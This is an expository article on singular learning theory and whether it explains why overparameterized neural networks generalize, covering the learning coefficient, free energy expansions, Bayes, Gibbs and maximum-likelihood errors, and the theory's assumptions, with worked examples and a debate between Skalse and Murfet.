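# Whether singular learning theory explains generalization in overparameterized networks

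## The generalization puzzle and the answer from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001. It deals with statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Its main tool is algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In recent years, a group around Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has applied the theory to deep learning. Some advocates think it explains why networks with more parameters than training examples still generalize, or predict well on new data.

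### Why counting parameters predicts failure

A model with d parameters, trained on n examples, is overparameterized when d is larger than the data, or the target function, would seem to need. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) illustrates the puzzle by comparing a polynomial with a neural network. Fitting a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 points leaves about 450,000 coefficients free, so the curve is unreliable between the points. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, classifies new digits well. Adding parameters will usually improve the network but probably make the polynomial worse.

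The network generalizes even though it is as flexible as its size suggests. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n parameters, plus one for each input coordinate, can fit any labels on n points. For 50,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, that is about 101,000 parameters, a fifth of the number in Skalse's network. In practice, large networks do fit randomly assigned labels.

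Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, describe the textbook trade-off, in which extra parameters reduce bias (the model can get closer to the truth) but raise variance (the fit depends more on the accidents of the sample). The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, penalizes the second effect by adding (d/2) log n to a model's misfit on the training data, and it favors the model with the lowest total. For the MNIST network, the penalty alone is about 2.7 million. Guessing all 50,000 digits at random, with no parameters, gives a total of about 115,000, so BIC favors guessing over the network.

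BIC relies on an approximation for large n, so the exact figure means little at this size. Wei, Murfet and colleagues point out a more basic problem in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022), which is that the derivation of BIC holds only for "regular" models, and deep networks are not regular. Watanabe had already made the same point about singular models in general in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012).

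### Regular and singular models

A model here is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter setting w. For a network that predicts a number, the distribution is usually a normal distribution centred on the network's output. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameter settings. After n examples, it multiplies the prior at each setting by the probability that setting gives to those examples, then rescales the result to get the posterior. It predicts by averaging over the posterior. Ordinary training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts one parameter setting in small steps to reduce the training error and stops at a single point.

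To measure how wrong a parameter setting is, the theory uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to the model at w,

K(w) = the average, over x drawn from q, of log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ].

K(w) is zero exactly where the model reproduces q and positive elsewhere. For a network with normal noise of variance one, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true function. The basic theorems assume the truth is realizable, meaning K(w) = 0 for at least one w.

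In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is invertible everywhere. A singular model fails at least one of these conditions.

A single hidden unit is enough to violate both conditions. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes a·ReLU(bx), with input weight b and output weight a. Multiplying b by any positive number α and dividing a by α leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(αbx) = α·ReLU(bx). The pair (a, b) can therefore move along a curve without changing the function the network computes, and the Fisher information in the direction of that curve is zero. Wei and colleagues show that for ReLU networks the Fisher matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial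 weight setting.

This symmetry does little to explain the puzzle. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units on MNIST has 477,010 parameters and 600 such rescalings, so removing them all would eliminate about one parameter in 800. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet calls such symmetries boring because they exist at every point of parameter space and one could divide them out. He is interested in degeneracy that differs from place to place. For instance, if a unit's output weight a is zero, its input weights can take any values without effect. Some solutions have many more parameters that have no effect than others do, and SLT is largely a way of measuring how many.

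### The learning coefficient

The measure works by volume. Take all parameter settings whose divergence K(w) is at most some small ε, and ask how much prior probability v(ε) they hold. As ε shrinks to zero,

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1. In a singular model λ is at most d/2, given a prior that is positive on the best-fitting parameters.

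Two small cases illustrate the definition. First let K(w) = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with a uniform prior. The condition K ≤ ε means that w lies within √ε of zero, an interval of length 2√ε out of a total length of 2. So v(ε) = ε^(1/2), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, matching d/2 for one parameter.

Now let K(a, b) = a²b² on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1. This is the loss of the simplest two-layer network, with output abx, when the true function is zero and the inputs have a suitable scale. The loss vanishes along both axes, which cross at the origin. The condition K ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε. In the positive quarter of the square, the strip with a below √ε contributes an area of √ε, and for larger a the allowed b runs up to √ε/a, which integrates to √ε · log(1/√ε). By symmetry the prior volume is the same expression:

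v(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, although d/2 = 1. At ε = one millionth, the near-perfect parameters hold about 0.8 per cent of the prior. For the regular loss a² + b² on the same square, the near-perfect parameters hold less than one part in a million, about ten thousand times less.

Few losses can be integrated this directly. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives a general method, which depends on a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka. For any real-analytic K, there are new coordinates in which K is locally a product of even powers, with a factor u^(2k) for each coordinate u, and the volume element gains a factor |u|^h. Each coordinate with k above zero gives the number (h+1)/(2k). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it at once. The loss a²b² is already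 a product, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and adds a factor |u| to the area element, so λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, the value for a regular model.

### The free energy, and why a small λ means low complexity

Bayesians compare models by the free energy F_n, which is minus the log of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the n observed examples. Lower is better. For a regular model it grows as

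F_n = n S_n + (d/2) log n + a bounded term,

and this is where BIC comes from. Watanabe proved that for a singular model, under conditions on K and on the variance of the log-likelihoods,

F_n = n S_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Here S_n is the average of −log q over the examples. This is the true distribution's score, which no model can beat on average. The remaining terms are the extra loss from not knowing the right parameters in advance.

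The volume definition shows where that penalty comes from. After n examples, the parameter settings that the data have not ruled out are roughly those with K below 1/n. Their share of the prior is v(1/n), and the penalty is −log v(1/n), which is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n up to a constant. With a million examples, the two volumes computed above give a penalty of 4.8 for a²b² and 14.1 for a² + b².

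λ measures how finely the learner must tune the parameters to match the truth more closely. If a regular model with d parameters gets ten times more data, only a fraction 10^(−d/2) of the settings that looked good before will still look good. In a singular model the fraction is about 10^(−λ), so when λ is smaller, good settings are more plentiful and take less data to find. Wei and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) supports this reading with a proof that, at any local minimum, the number of directions in which the loss curves upward (the rank of its matrix of second derivatives) is at most twice the λ of that minimum's neighbourhood. The inequality can be strict. For example, the loss a²b² has no curvature at the origin,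 yet 2λ = 1 there.

As Wei and colleagues stress, this measure of complexity, λ, depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, so the same network can have a small λ when the true distribution is simple and a larger one when it is not.

The learning coefficient λ can also differ between regions of a single network's parameter space. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) approximates the free energy of a neighbourhood of a solution u as n times the loss at u plus λ(u) log n, where n is the number of training examples. The posterior gives most weight to the neighbourhood where this sum is lowest. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example than another's, but its λ is lower by 10. On these two terms alone, the solution with lower λ has more posterior weight until n reaches about 117,000, after which the more accurate solution has more.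 Liam Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* attributes networks' capacity to generalize to this trade-off.

### Who claims what

Watanabe holds that singularities lower both the free energy and the prediction error, provided that the learning is Bayesian, and he therefore counts the degeneracy of deep networks as an advantage. The claim about prediction rests on a theorem that the average error of the Bayesian prediction falls as λ/n. For ReLU networks that can represent the true function, Nagayasu and Watanabe proved an upper bound on the free energy that does not rise as one adds surplus layers.

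Jesse Hoogland, a researcher in Murfet's circle, went further in a widely read post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023). He argued that more complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, fewer effective parameters mean simpler functions, and simpler functions generalize better. The first step nearly restates what λ measures. The second is much weaker, since λ measures how many parameter settings lie near a function, and nothing in its definition requires the function to be simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse attacks this step, arguing that one can construct models in which low λ goes with complicated functions. Hoogland also had doubts, the largest about what Bayesian inference has to do with SGD.

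*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) makes a looser version of the claim, attributing the failure of classical generalization bounds to the singular nature of networks. That is right about BIC, which counts parameters, but not about bounds based on the variety of functions a model can express. Those bounds count two parameter settings with the same function only once, and they fail for large networks because the networks can express such a wide variety of functions.

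Murfet replied to Skalse in 2023 by splitting the puzzle into two questions, and the distinction does a good deal to sort the evidence:

(i) How can any overparameterized model generalize well, when criteria such as BIC count so heavily against it?

(ii) Why do neural networks in particular, among all overparameterized models, generalize well on real data?

Murfet thought SLT came close to answering question (i). He said it was still unclear whether a limit of infinite data suits practice, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether the theory's condition on variances holds in the cases that matter. Skalse conceded the point but thought it minor, since a Bayesian who gives some prior probability to every computable hypothesis has no reason to care about parameter counts. The gap between Bayes and SGD has been hard to close. In *The Local Learning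 Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues (2023) expected λ to be useful outside the Bayesian setting but called its connection with generalization there unknown, and in November 2026 Muta and Imaizumi still described that connection as empirical.

On question (ii), Murfet conceded most of Skalse's case. The results specific to neural networks at the time were a handful of learning coefficients and bounds for small or simplified architectures. He said that nobody understood what sets networks apart from other singular models or what makes a dataset "natural". But he claimed that if prediction error depends on the loss a network reaches, on λ, and on a constant ν that measures how much the log-likelihoods vary across the posterior, then the theory narrows the question to why networks trained on real data end up with low values of all three.

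## What the theorems prove about Bayes, Gibbs and maximum-likelihood error

Watanabe's claim that singularities lower prediction error concerns the Bayes learner, which averages its predictions over the posterior. He also worked out the error of the Gibbs learner, which draws one parameter setting at random from the posterior, and of the maximum-likelihood learner, which keeps only the best-fitting setting. Degeneracy affects these learners very differently, and a trained network, which is a single parameter setting, is not obviously like the Bayes learner.

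### The Bayes error as an increase in free energy

Write Z_n for the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the first n examples, so that F_n = −log Z_n. The Bayesian prediction for the next example is a ratio of two such averages:

p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n) = Z_{n+1} / Z_n.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, the loss on the new example is F_{n+1} − F_n. Averaged over the data, this loss has two parts. One is S, the entropy of the true distribution, which even a perfect predictor would pay. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the prediction, which is the Bayes generalization error G_n. So, as Nagayasu and Watanabe put it,

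E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n] − S,

and this holds exactly, for every n.

The geometry enters through the expansion of the free energy, which Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, had already proved in an early form. If E[F_n] is about nS + λ log n, then one more example adds S + λ log(1 + 1/n). The entropy cancels, and log(1 + 1/n) is close to 1/n when n is large, which leaves

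E[G_n] ≈ λ/n.

For a regular model this is d/(2n).

For a one-parameter example, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner knows the variance but not the mean. With a very wide prior, its prediction after n examples is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 1 + 1/n. The average divergence from the truth to this prediction is exactly ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is how much ½ log n grows when n increases by one.

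The remainder in the expansion of F_n is bounded, but it can still change by more than λ/n from one n to the next, so a bound on the free energy does not give a bound on the error at each n. For this reason, Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound on the prediction error of deep ReLU networks assumes that the error has an expansion of this kind. Without that assumption, one can still sum the exact identity over the first n examples, which gives a total error of E[F_n] − nS, or about λ log n. With λ = 500 and n = 50,000, the total is about 5,400 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). For models whose log-likelihood is analytic in the parameters, Watanabe proved the λ/n law separately by studying the posterior itself.

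### Four errors and a second constant

That proof, from Watanabe's (2007) *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, covers four errors together. The first is the Bayes generalization error discussed above. The second is the Gibbs generalization error, the average of K(w) over the posterior, which is the expected error of a learner that draws one parameter setting w from the posterior and predicts with it alone. The other two are the training versions of these errors, which average over the n training examples instead of new data. A training error can be negative, because a fitted model can give the training examples a higher probability than the true distribution does.

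The four errors depend on λ and the singular fluctuation ν. Let t = nK(w). By the volume law, the prior density of t near zero is proportional to t^(λ−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. The likelihood multiplies this density by e^(−t + √t·ξ), where ξ is a random quantity that reflects chance variation in the sample. It is positive where a parameter setting fits the sample better than K(w) predicts. If ξ were zero, t would follow a gamma distribution with mean λ, and a random draw from the posterior would have an average error of λ/n.

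Now let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over the posterior. The Gibbs generalization error is ⟨t⟩/n and the Gibbs training error is ⟨t − √t·ξ⟩/n. Integration by parts gives

2⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t·ξ⟩ = 2λ

for any ξ, so the two Gibbs errors add up to 2λ/n. Their difference is ⟨√t·ξ⟩/n. Averaged over datasets, this is 2ν/n, which makes the Gibbs errors (λ + ν)/n on new data and (λ − ν)/n on the training data.

The Bayes errors follow from a short expansion. The negative log of the posterior-averaged probability equals the posterior average of the negative log-probabilities minus half their variance, up to terms that vanish faster than 1/n. That half-variance is ν/n on both new and training examples, so averaging predictions over the posterior gives an error ν/n lower than using a single random draw from it. Here ν is half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, summed over the training examples.

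The table gives the formulas and two numerical cases, both with d = 10,000 parameters and n = 50,000 examples. In the singular case, λ = 500 and ν = 1,000, where the value of ν is only illustrative.

| Error | Formula | Regular model (λ = ν = d/2) | Regular, in nats | Singular, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization | λ/n | d/(2n) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Bayes training | (λ − 2ν)/n | −d/(2n) | −0.10 | −0.03 |
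| Gibbs generalization | (λ + ν)/n | d/n | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Gibbs training | (λ − ν)/n | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

In the normal-mean model, with d = 1, a random draw from the posterior has an average error of exactly 1/n and the Gibbs training error averages exactly zero, which agrees with the regular column. For a network with unit normal noise, the singular model's Gibbs error of 0.03 nats corresponds to a mean squared distance of 0.06 from the true function.

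In both kinds of model, the gap between training error and generalization error is 2ν/n for the Bayes and Gibbs learners alike. The learning coefficient λ does not appear in this gap, but it determines the midpoint of the two Gibbs errors, which is λ/n. A small λ therefore means a small Bayes error, but does not by itself mean that test loss will be close to training loss. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines ν as half the gap between the two Bayes errors in the limit.

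Theorists know much less about ν than about λ. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) notes that λ has a well-developed algebraic meaning, while researchers have understood ν mostly through identities about variances. *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) gave the first calculation of ν for a singular case, where it equals λ, and conjectured that the two differ in general. The posterior prefers regions of low λ because of the expansion of the free energy. Since ν does not appear in that expansion, this preference does not guarantee a low ν.

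However, one can estimate ν from the data. Watanabe stresses that the posterior variance of the log-likelihoods provides an estimate of the gap between training and generalization loss without knowledge of λ, ν or the true distribution. His widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds this estimate to the training loss.

Watanabe tested both the λ/n law and WAIC on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer. The true function needed three hidden units, and he trained on 500 examples, sampling from the posterior and averaging over 25 datasets. Going from three hidden units to six doubles the number of parameters from 36 to 72, so the regular formula d/(2n) would double the error from 0.036 to 0.072. With the known λ, the λ/n law predicts a rise from 0.027 to 0.034, and Watanabe measured a rise from 0.028 to 0.035. On average, WAIC was about a tenth lower than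 the measured error. The agreement is good, but the model is very small and entirely linear, and in 2022 Wei and colleagues knew of no experimental check of the law outside models of this type.

Errors on individual datasets varied around these averages with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the mean. More data would not remove that spread, because Watanabe proved that n times the error converges to a random variable. The formulas therefore describe the average over many datasets. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) shows that the sum of the Bayes generalization error and the cross-validation error (an estimate made by predicting held-out training examples) depends only on λ in the limit. So when the cross-validation error is unusually low for a dataset, the generalization error is unusually high.

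These theorems give the exact coefficient of 1/n in the limit, whereas a typical generalization bound gives only an upper bound on the error, which may be far too large. But the limit holds the model, its d parameters and the true distribution fixed while n grows, and an overparameterized network has more parameters than training examples. The regular formula, like BIC, does not apply to the MNIST network with 477,010 parameters, where it gives an error of 4.8 nats, more than the 2.3 nats from guessing. Replacing d/2 by a small λ gives a more plausible number, but the theorem does not establish how large n must be for that number to be reliable. Convergence can also be slow. For the loss a²b², whose multiplicity is 2, the increase in the penalty per additional example is still more than a tenth below λ/n at a million examples. Work on finite samples has begun to address this, and the bounds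 in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) are again governed by λ.

### The cost of taking the best fit

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter setting that gives the training data the highest probability. Near a true parameter with fluctuation ξ, the training error is (t − √t·ξ)/n and the generalization error is t/n. If ξ is positive, the training error is lowest at √t = ξ/2, where it equals −ξ²/(4n) and the generalization error equals ξ²/(4n). The best fit lies where ξ is largest, and its generalization error equals the amount by which its training error falls below zero.

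The average error of maximum likelihood is therefore C/n, where C is the average of the maximum of ξ²/4 over all true parameters and all directions leading away from the set they form. In a regular model there is one true parameter and the directions form a sphere, so C = d/2 and maximum likelihood does as well as Bayes to leading order. In a singular model the maximum can be taken over a much larger set, which usually makes C larger.

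A model with two parameters makes the effect visible. Let the output be a·sin(bx) plus unit normal noise, with x spread evenly from 0 to 2π and b a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Suppose the true function is zero. Then a = 0 is correct for every b, and near each of these 1,000 true points K = a²/4, so λ = 1/2. For a given frequency b, the best amplitude raises the log-likelihood of the training data by half the square of a standard normal variable. The largest of 1,000 such gains, which are nearly independent, averages about 5.9. The errors for large n are then:

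| Learner | Sine model | Regular model with two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.5/n | 1/n |
| Gibbs | about 3.2/n | 2/n |
| Maximum likelihood | about 5.9/n | 1/n |

The Gibbs error corresponds to a ν of about 2.7, more than five times λ. Degeneracy has halved the Bayes error and raised the Gibbs and maximum-likelihood errors. The Bayes limit stays at 0.5/n however many frequencies the model allows, while the maximum-likelihood error grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

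Watanabe uses a·sin(bx), where the frequency b can be any real number, to explain why his theorems require a compact (closed and bounded) parameter space. When a = 0 is among the true parameters, no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because some faster oscillation can always pass closer to the data.

Neural networks have a similar freedom when they have more hidden units than the true function needs. In *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, Kenji Fukumizu studied how much the best fit's log-likelihood on the training data can exceed the true function's. In a regular model the expected gain approaches d/2. Fukumizu proved that with at least two redundant hidden units the gain grows at least as fast as log n. A rough reason is that two steep units side by side can make a narrow bump, which can be placed at any of about n positions in the data, and the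 largest of n chance gains grows like log n. The result requires weights of unlimited size and covers only the fit to the training data. If the symmetry between training gain and test loss carried over, the error on new data would fall no faster than (log n)/n, but the theorem does not prove this.

Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, bounded the error on new data for least-squares fitting, which is maximum likelihood under normal noise, in a simple setting where the network has surplus units. The expected training error was lower than in a regular model and the expected generalization error was higher, so he concluded that neural networks overfit more than regular models do.

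Fukumizu remarks in an abstract for *Information geometry and its applications* that the number of degrees of freedom at a singularity can be infinite when measured by how much the maximum-likelihood estimate fluctuates. The learning coefficient at the same singularity would give fewer than d effective parameters. Both counts are correct because they apply to different learners. An averaging learner benefits from the large volume of near-perfect parameters around the singularity, whereas a learner that takes the best fit has more ways to fit noise.

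Degeneracy does not always hurt maximum likelihood, though. Wei and colleagues, drawing on a theorem in Watanabe's 2009 textbook, say that C is far above d/2 in singular models, but the linear network with six hidden units is a counterexample. Its two weight matrices can produce any 6×6 matrix, so maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares on 36 numbers, and its error at n = 500 is about 36/1,000, or 0.036. That is barely worse than the Bayes value of 0.034, and half of d/(2n). The 36 surplus parameters give the network more ways to write the same functions but no new functions that could fit noise. Maximum likelihood does badly in the sine model because small changes in a can turn the true function into many different ones.

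Wei and colleagues also looked for the advantage of averaging in small ReLU networks. They trained each network to a single parameter setting by maximum a posteriori estimation (MAP), which is maximum likelihood with the prior taken into account. Then they froze the early layers and sampled the posterior over only the last one or two layers, at most 18 parameters. Across 30 training sets for each sample size, averaging over those samples usually gave a lower error on new data than the single setting did. The advantage was smaller in the deeper networks. Contrary to their expectations, sampling the last layer alone often worked better than sampling the last two, and they suspected that the sampler had trouble with the singular geometry. The experiment supports the direction of the theory, but it cannot test the λ/n law because most of each network stayed at a single point.

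### Which error resembles a network's test error

If a trained network behaves like the Bayesian average, a small λ is enough for good prediction. If it behaves like the best fit, the same degeneracy may be a liability. Murfet, in his comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, takes the Gibbs error to be the closest match to what practitioners call test error, and writes it as

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

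where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution that training has reached. Practitioners measure the test error of one trained network and use it to choose between models. If SGD returns something like a random draw from the posterior, they are in effect comparing Gibbs errors. The Bayes error would describe the combined prediction of a great many networks, weighted by the posterior, which hardly anyone computes.

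This is a reasonable choice among the errors for which theorems exist, but it depends on the "if", which Murfet assumed there without argument. He also allowed for some hand-waving in matching training steps to numbers of samples.

Murfet's choice also weakens the simplest explanation, that low λ accounts for good generalization. In the example with λ = 500 and ν = 1,000, two thirds of the Gibbs error comes from ν. Halving λ would halve the Bayes error, from 0.01 to 0.005, but would reduce the Gibbs error only from 0.03 to 0.025 if ν stayed the same. Measuring a small λ in a trained network therefore doesn't show that its Gibbs error is small, because ν may still be large.

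Training may take a network past a typical posterior draw and closer to the best fit. In the regime of the theorems, the average training loss of a posterior draw is S + (λ − ν)/n, which approaches the entropy S as n grows. A network that fits noisy labels exactly has a training loss far below S, so it is not a typical draw in that regime. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) trained networks with surplus hidden units by gradient descent and found strong overtraining, in which the error on new data got worse as training went on.

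Watanabe's formulas cover the ground between a posterior draw and the best fit by means of an inverse temperature β, a power to which one raises the likelihood before forming the posterior. Ordinary Bayesian inference has β = 1, and as β grows the posterior contracts onto the best-fitting parameters. The Gibbs error at inverse temperature β is

(λ/β + ν(β))/n,

where ν now depends on β. The contribution of λ shrinks as β rises, and in the limit only the fluctuation term is left. In the example, a network that behaved like a draw at β = 10 would owe only 0.001 nats of its error to λ. The rest would be ν(10)/n, and theorists have worked out ν only in special cases.

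## What the theorems assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail

The formulas for the Bayes and Gibbs errors depend on assumptions that large networks only partly meet. The formulas describe the limit in which n grows while d stays fixed. The basic theorems assume that the truth is realizable and that the log-likelihoods have a property called relatively finite variance. Watanabe also assumes that K(w) is analytic, that the parameter space is compact, and that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution.

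### Realizability and relatively finite variance

No setting of a language model's weights reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, so the divergence from the truth never reaches zero. The theory then measures every setting against the best one available. Write L(w) for the average loss on new data, L₀ for its lowest value and w₀ for a setting that attains it, and redefine K(w) as L(w) − L₀. The log-likelihood ratio

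f(x, w) = log [ p(x|w₀) / p(x|w) ]

is the amount by which w₀ beats w on example x, and its average is K(w). It has relatively finite variance if, for some constant c > 0 and every w,

E[f(x, w)] ≥ c · E[f(x, w)²].

The proof needs this inequality to control noise. A parameter setting with K(w) slightly above zero fits the training data worse by nK(w) nats on average, with random variation of about √n times the typical size of f. The inequality keeps the typical size of f below a constant times √K(w), so the total difference in fit can be written as t − √t·ξ, where t = nK(w) and ξ is of order 1. In Hironaka's coordinates, K is a product of even powers, u^(2k), and the inequality guarantees that f is divisible by u^k. The quotient is analytic, and its normalized sum over the data, ξ, converges to a Gaussian process.

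If the truth is realizable, the inequality holds wherever f stays bounded, because K(w) is then the average of f + e^(−f) − 1, which is close to f²/2 when f is small. The inequality also holds for regular models, realizable or not. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, it fails in general when the truth is unrealizable and the model is singular, as is usually the case for neural networks.

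The inequality also implies that all of a model's optimal settings make identical predictions, however many there are. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) give a one-line proof in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. Suppose w₁ and w₂ both attain the lowest loss, and take w₁ as the reference setting. The average of f at w₂ is L(w₂) − L(w₁) = 0, so by the inequality the average of f² is also zero. Then f is zero for every x, so w₁ and w₂ give the same distribution.

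Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, looked for the weakest condition under which the error formulas survive without realizability. Let p₀ be the single best distribution in the model. He calls the problem renormalizable if, for settings close to p₀,

L(w) − L₀ ≥ A · D(p₀ ‖ p_w)

for some constant A > 0, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The left side is how much worse w predicts the actual data than p₀ does, and the right side measures how different the two distributions are. Under this condition the four formulas hold as before, except that L₀ replaces the entropy of the truth. The Bayes loss is L₀ + λ/n, for instance.

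The second constant, ν, can change even in this favourable case. If a regular model assumes noise of variance 1 when the real noise has variance 4, λ is still d/2, but ν is four times as large, at 2d. The Gibbs error above L₀ therefore rises from d/n to 2.5d/n, while the Bayes error does not change.

Watanabe also constructed a case where the condition fails. The data are pairs (x, y) from a standard normal distribution centred on the origin. The model is the same distribution with its centre moved to (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), where a is the only parameter. The squared distance from this centre to the origin is a⁴ + 1, so K(a) = a⁴/2 and the best setting is a = 0, which puts the centre at (0, 1). Near a = 0, the model's divergence from p₀, the model at a = 0, is about a²/2, which grows much faster than K(a). The centre moves almost along a circle around the origin, so different settings of a make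 different predictions of almost equal quality.

The systematic term is then na⁴/2, while the noise is about √n·a. They balance when a is about n^(−1/6), where K(a) is of order n^(−2/3). This rate replaces 1/n for all four errors. With about a million examples, a² is still 0.01, and the learner is choosing among visibly different distributions. The Gibbs loss is above L₀ by an amount of order n^(−2/3), and the Bayes loss is below L₀ by the same amount, because an average over points on an arc falls inside the arc and therefore closer to the truth. The information criterion WAIC still estimates the Bayes loss correctly to this order, although the posterior variance of the log-likelihoods, summed over the data, grows like n^(1/3) instead of settling at 2ν as it normally does.

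Nagayasu and Watanabe's own subject is the case in which several different distributions tie for best. Their example is a single sigmoid unit fitted to a symmetric function that rises, stays flat and falls again. One unit can match the rise or the fall but not both, so two mirror-image settings have exactly the same loss. For a finite number of such ties they derived

E[F_n] = nL₀ − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

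where λ̂ and m̂ are averages over the tied optima. If the generalization loss has an expansion of the same kind, it is L₀ − μ/(2√n) to leading order. The learning coefficient no longer appears in the leading correction.

To see why, suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.6. Both settings have a loss of L₀ = 0.714 nats per toss, against an entropy of 0.693. After n tosses the counts usually favour one setting by chance, and the posterior concentrates on it. But in a fraction of datasets proportional to 1/√n, the counts are nearly even and the posterior gives weight to both settings. The averaged prediction is then close to 0.5, which is better than either setting. Here μ is about 0.16, so the expected loss is about 0.008 below L₀ after 100 tosses and 0.0008 below it after 10,000. Predictions therefore get worse on average as data accumulate.

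Exact ties need a symmetry in the data and should be rare in practice, but near ties have the same effect until the sample is large. If the losses of two solutions differ by δ per example, the solutions are effectively tied until n reaches about V/δ², where V is the variance of the difference between their log-likelihoods on one example. With V = 0.16, as in the coin example, and δ = 0.001, that is about 160,000 examples.

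This affects the trade-off between accuracy and degeneracy. In the earlier example, the more accurate solution overtakes the more degenerate one at about 117,000 examples, where the advantages in loss and in λ each contribute about 117 nats. With V = 0.16, the difference between the two training losses has a standard deviation of about 140 nats at that point, so the switch would happen at very different values of n on different datasets.

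It is still unknown whether large networks satisfy the relatively finite variance condition. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) assumes the condition holds, as do most calculations of λ.

### Analyticity

A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its own convergent power series. Resolution of singularities depends on this because it factors powers of the coordinates out of K, and a power series that is not identically zero has a lowest power to factor out. A smooth function may have no such power. An example is K(w) = e^(−1/w²), with K(0) = 0, on the interval from −1 to 1. All its derivatives vanish at zero, so its power series there is zero although the function is not. The region where K ≤ ε is |w| ≤ 1/√(log(1/ε)), and its volume shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. No positive λ describes this rate, and the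 free energy penalty grows as ½ log log n. At a million examples the penalty is 1.3 nats, compared with 6.9 for K = w².

ReLU networks fail the assumption in a milder way. Let the true function be ReLU(x), with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, and let the model be ReLU(x − b) with unit normal noise. Integrating the squared difference gives

K(b) = b²/4 − b³/6 for b ≥ 0, and K(b) = b²/4 − b³/12 for b ≤ 0.

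The third derivative of K jumps from −1/2 to −1 at the true parameter, b = 0, so K is not analytic at the one point where the theory requires it to be. The volume law still holds, with λ = 1/2, because the jump does not affect the leading term b²/4. A kink can therefore leave the volume law intact, but Hironaka's theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

Theorists have worked around the kinks in ReLU networks in two ways. Aoyagi splits the input space into regions on which the network is a polynomial in its weights, and Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the free energy of realizable ReLU networks from above without using resolution of singularities. More general work still assumes analyticity. For example, the local theory that Muta and Imaizumi published in November 2026 requires an analytic loss.

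Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the assumption of an analytic loss is more than a technicality. Advocates of the theory expect the posterior to concentrate around the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss meet. If so, one could understand a network's behaviour by studying those few points. Skalse describes a non-analytic loss with two parameters whose most singular point is easy to identify. A random walk on this loss comes close to that point more often than to any other single point of low loss, but it spends most of its time elsewhere, so the singular point doesn't dominate the posterior.

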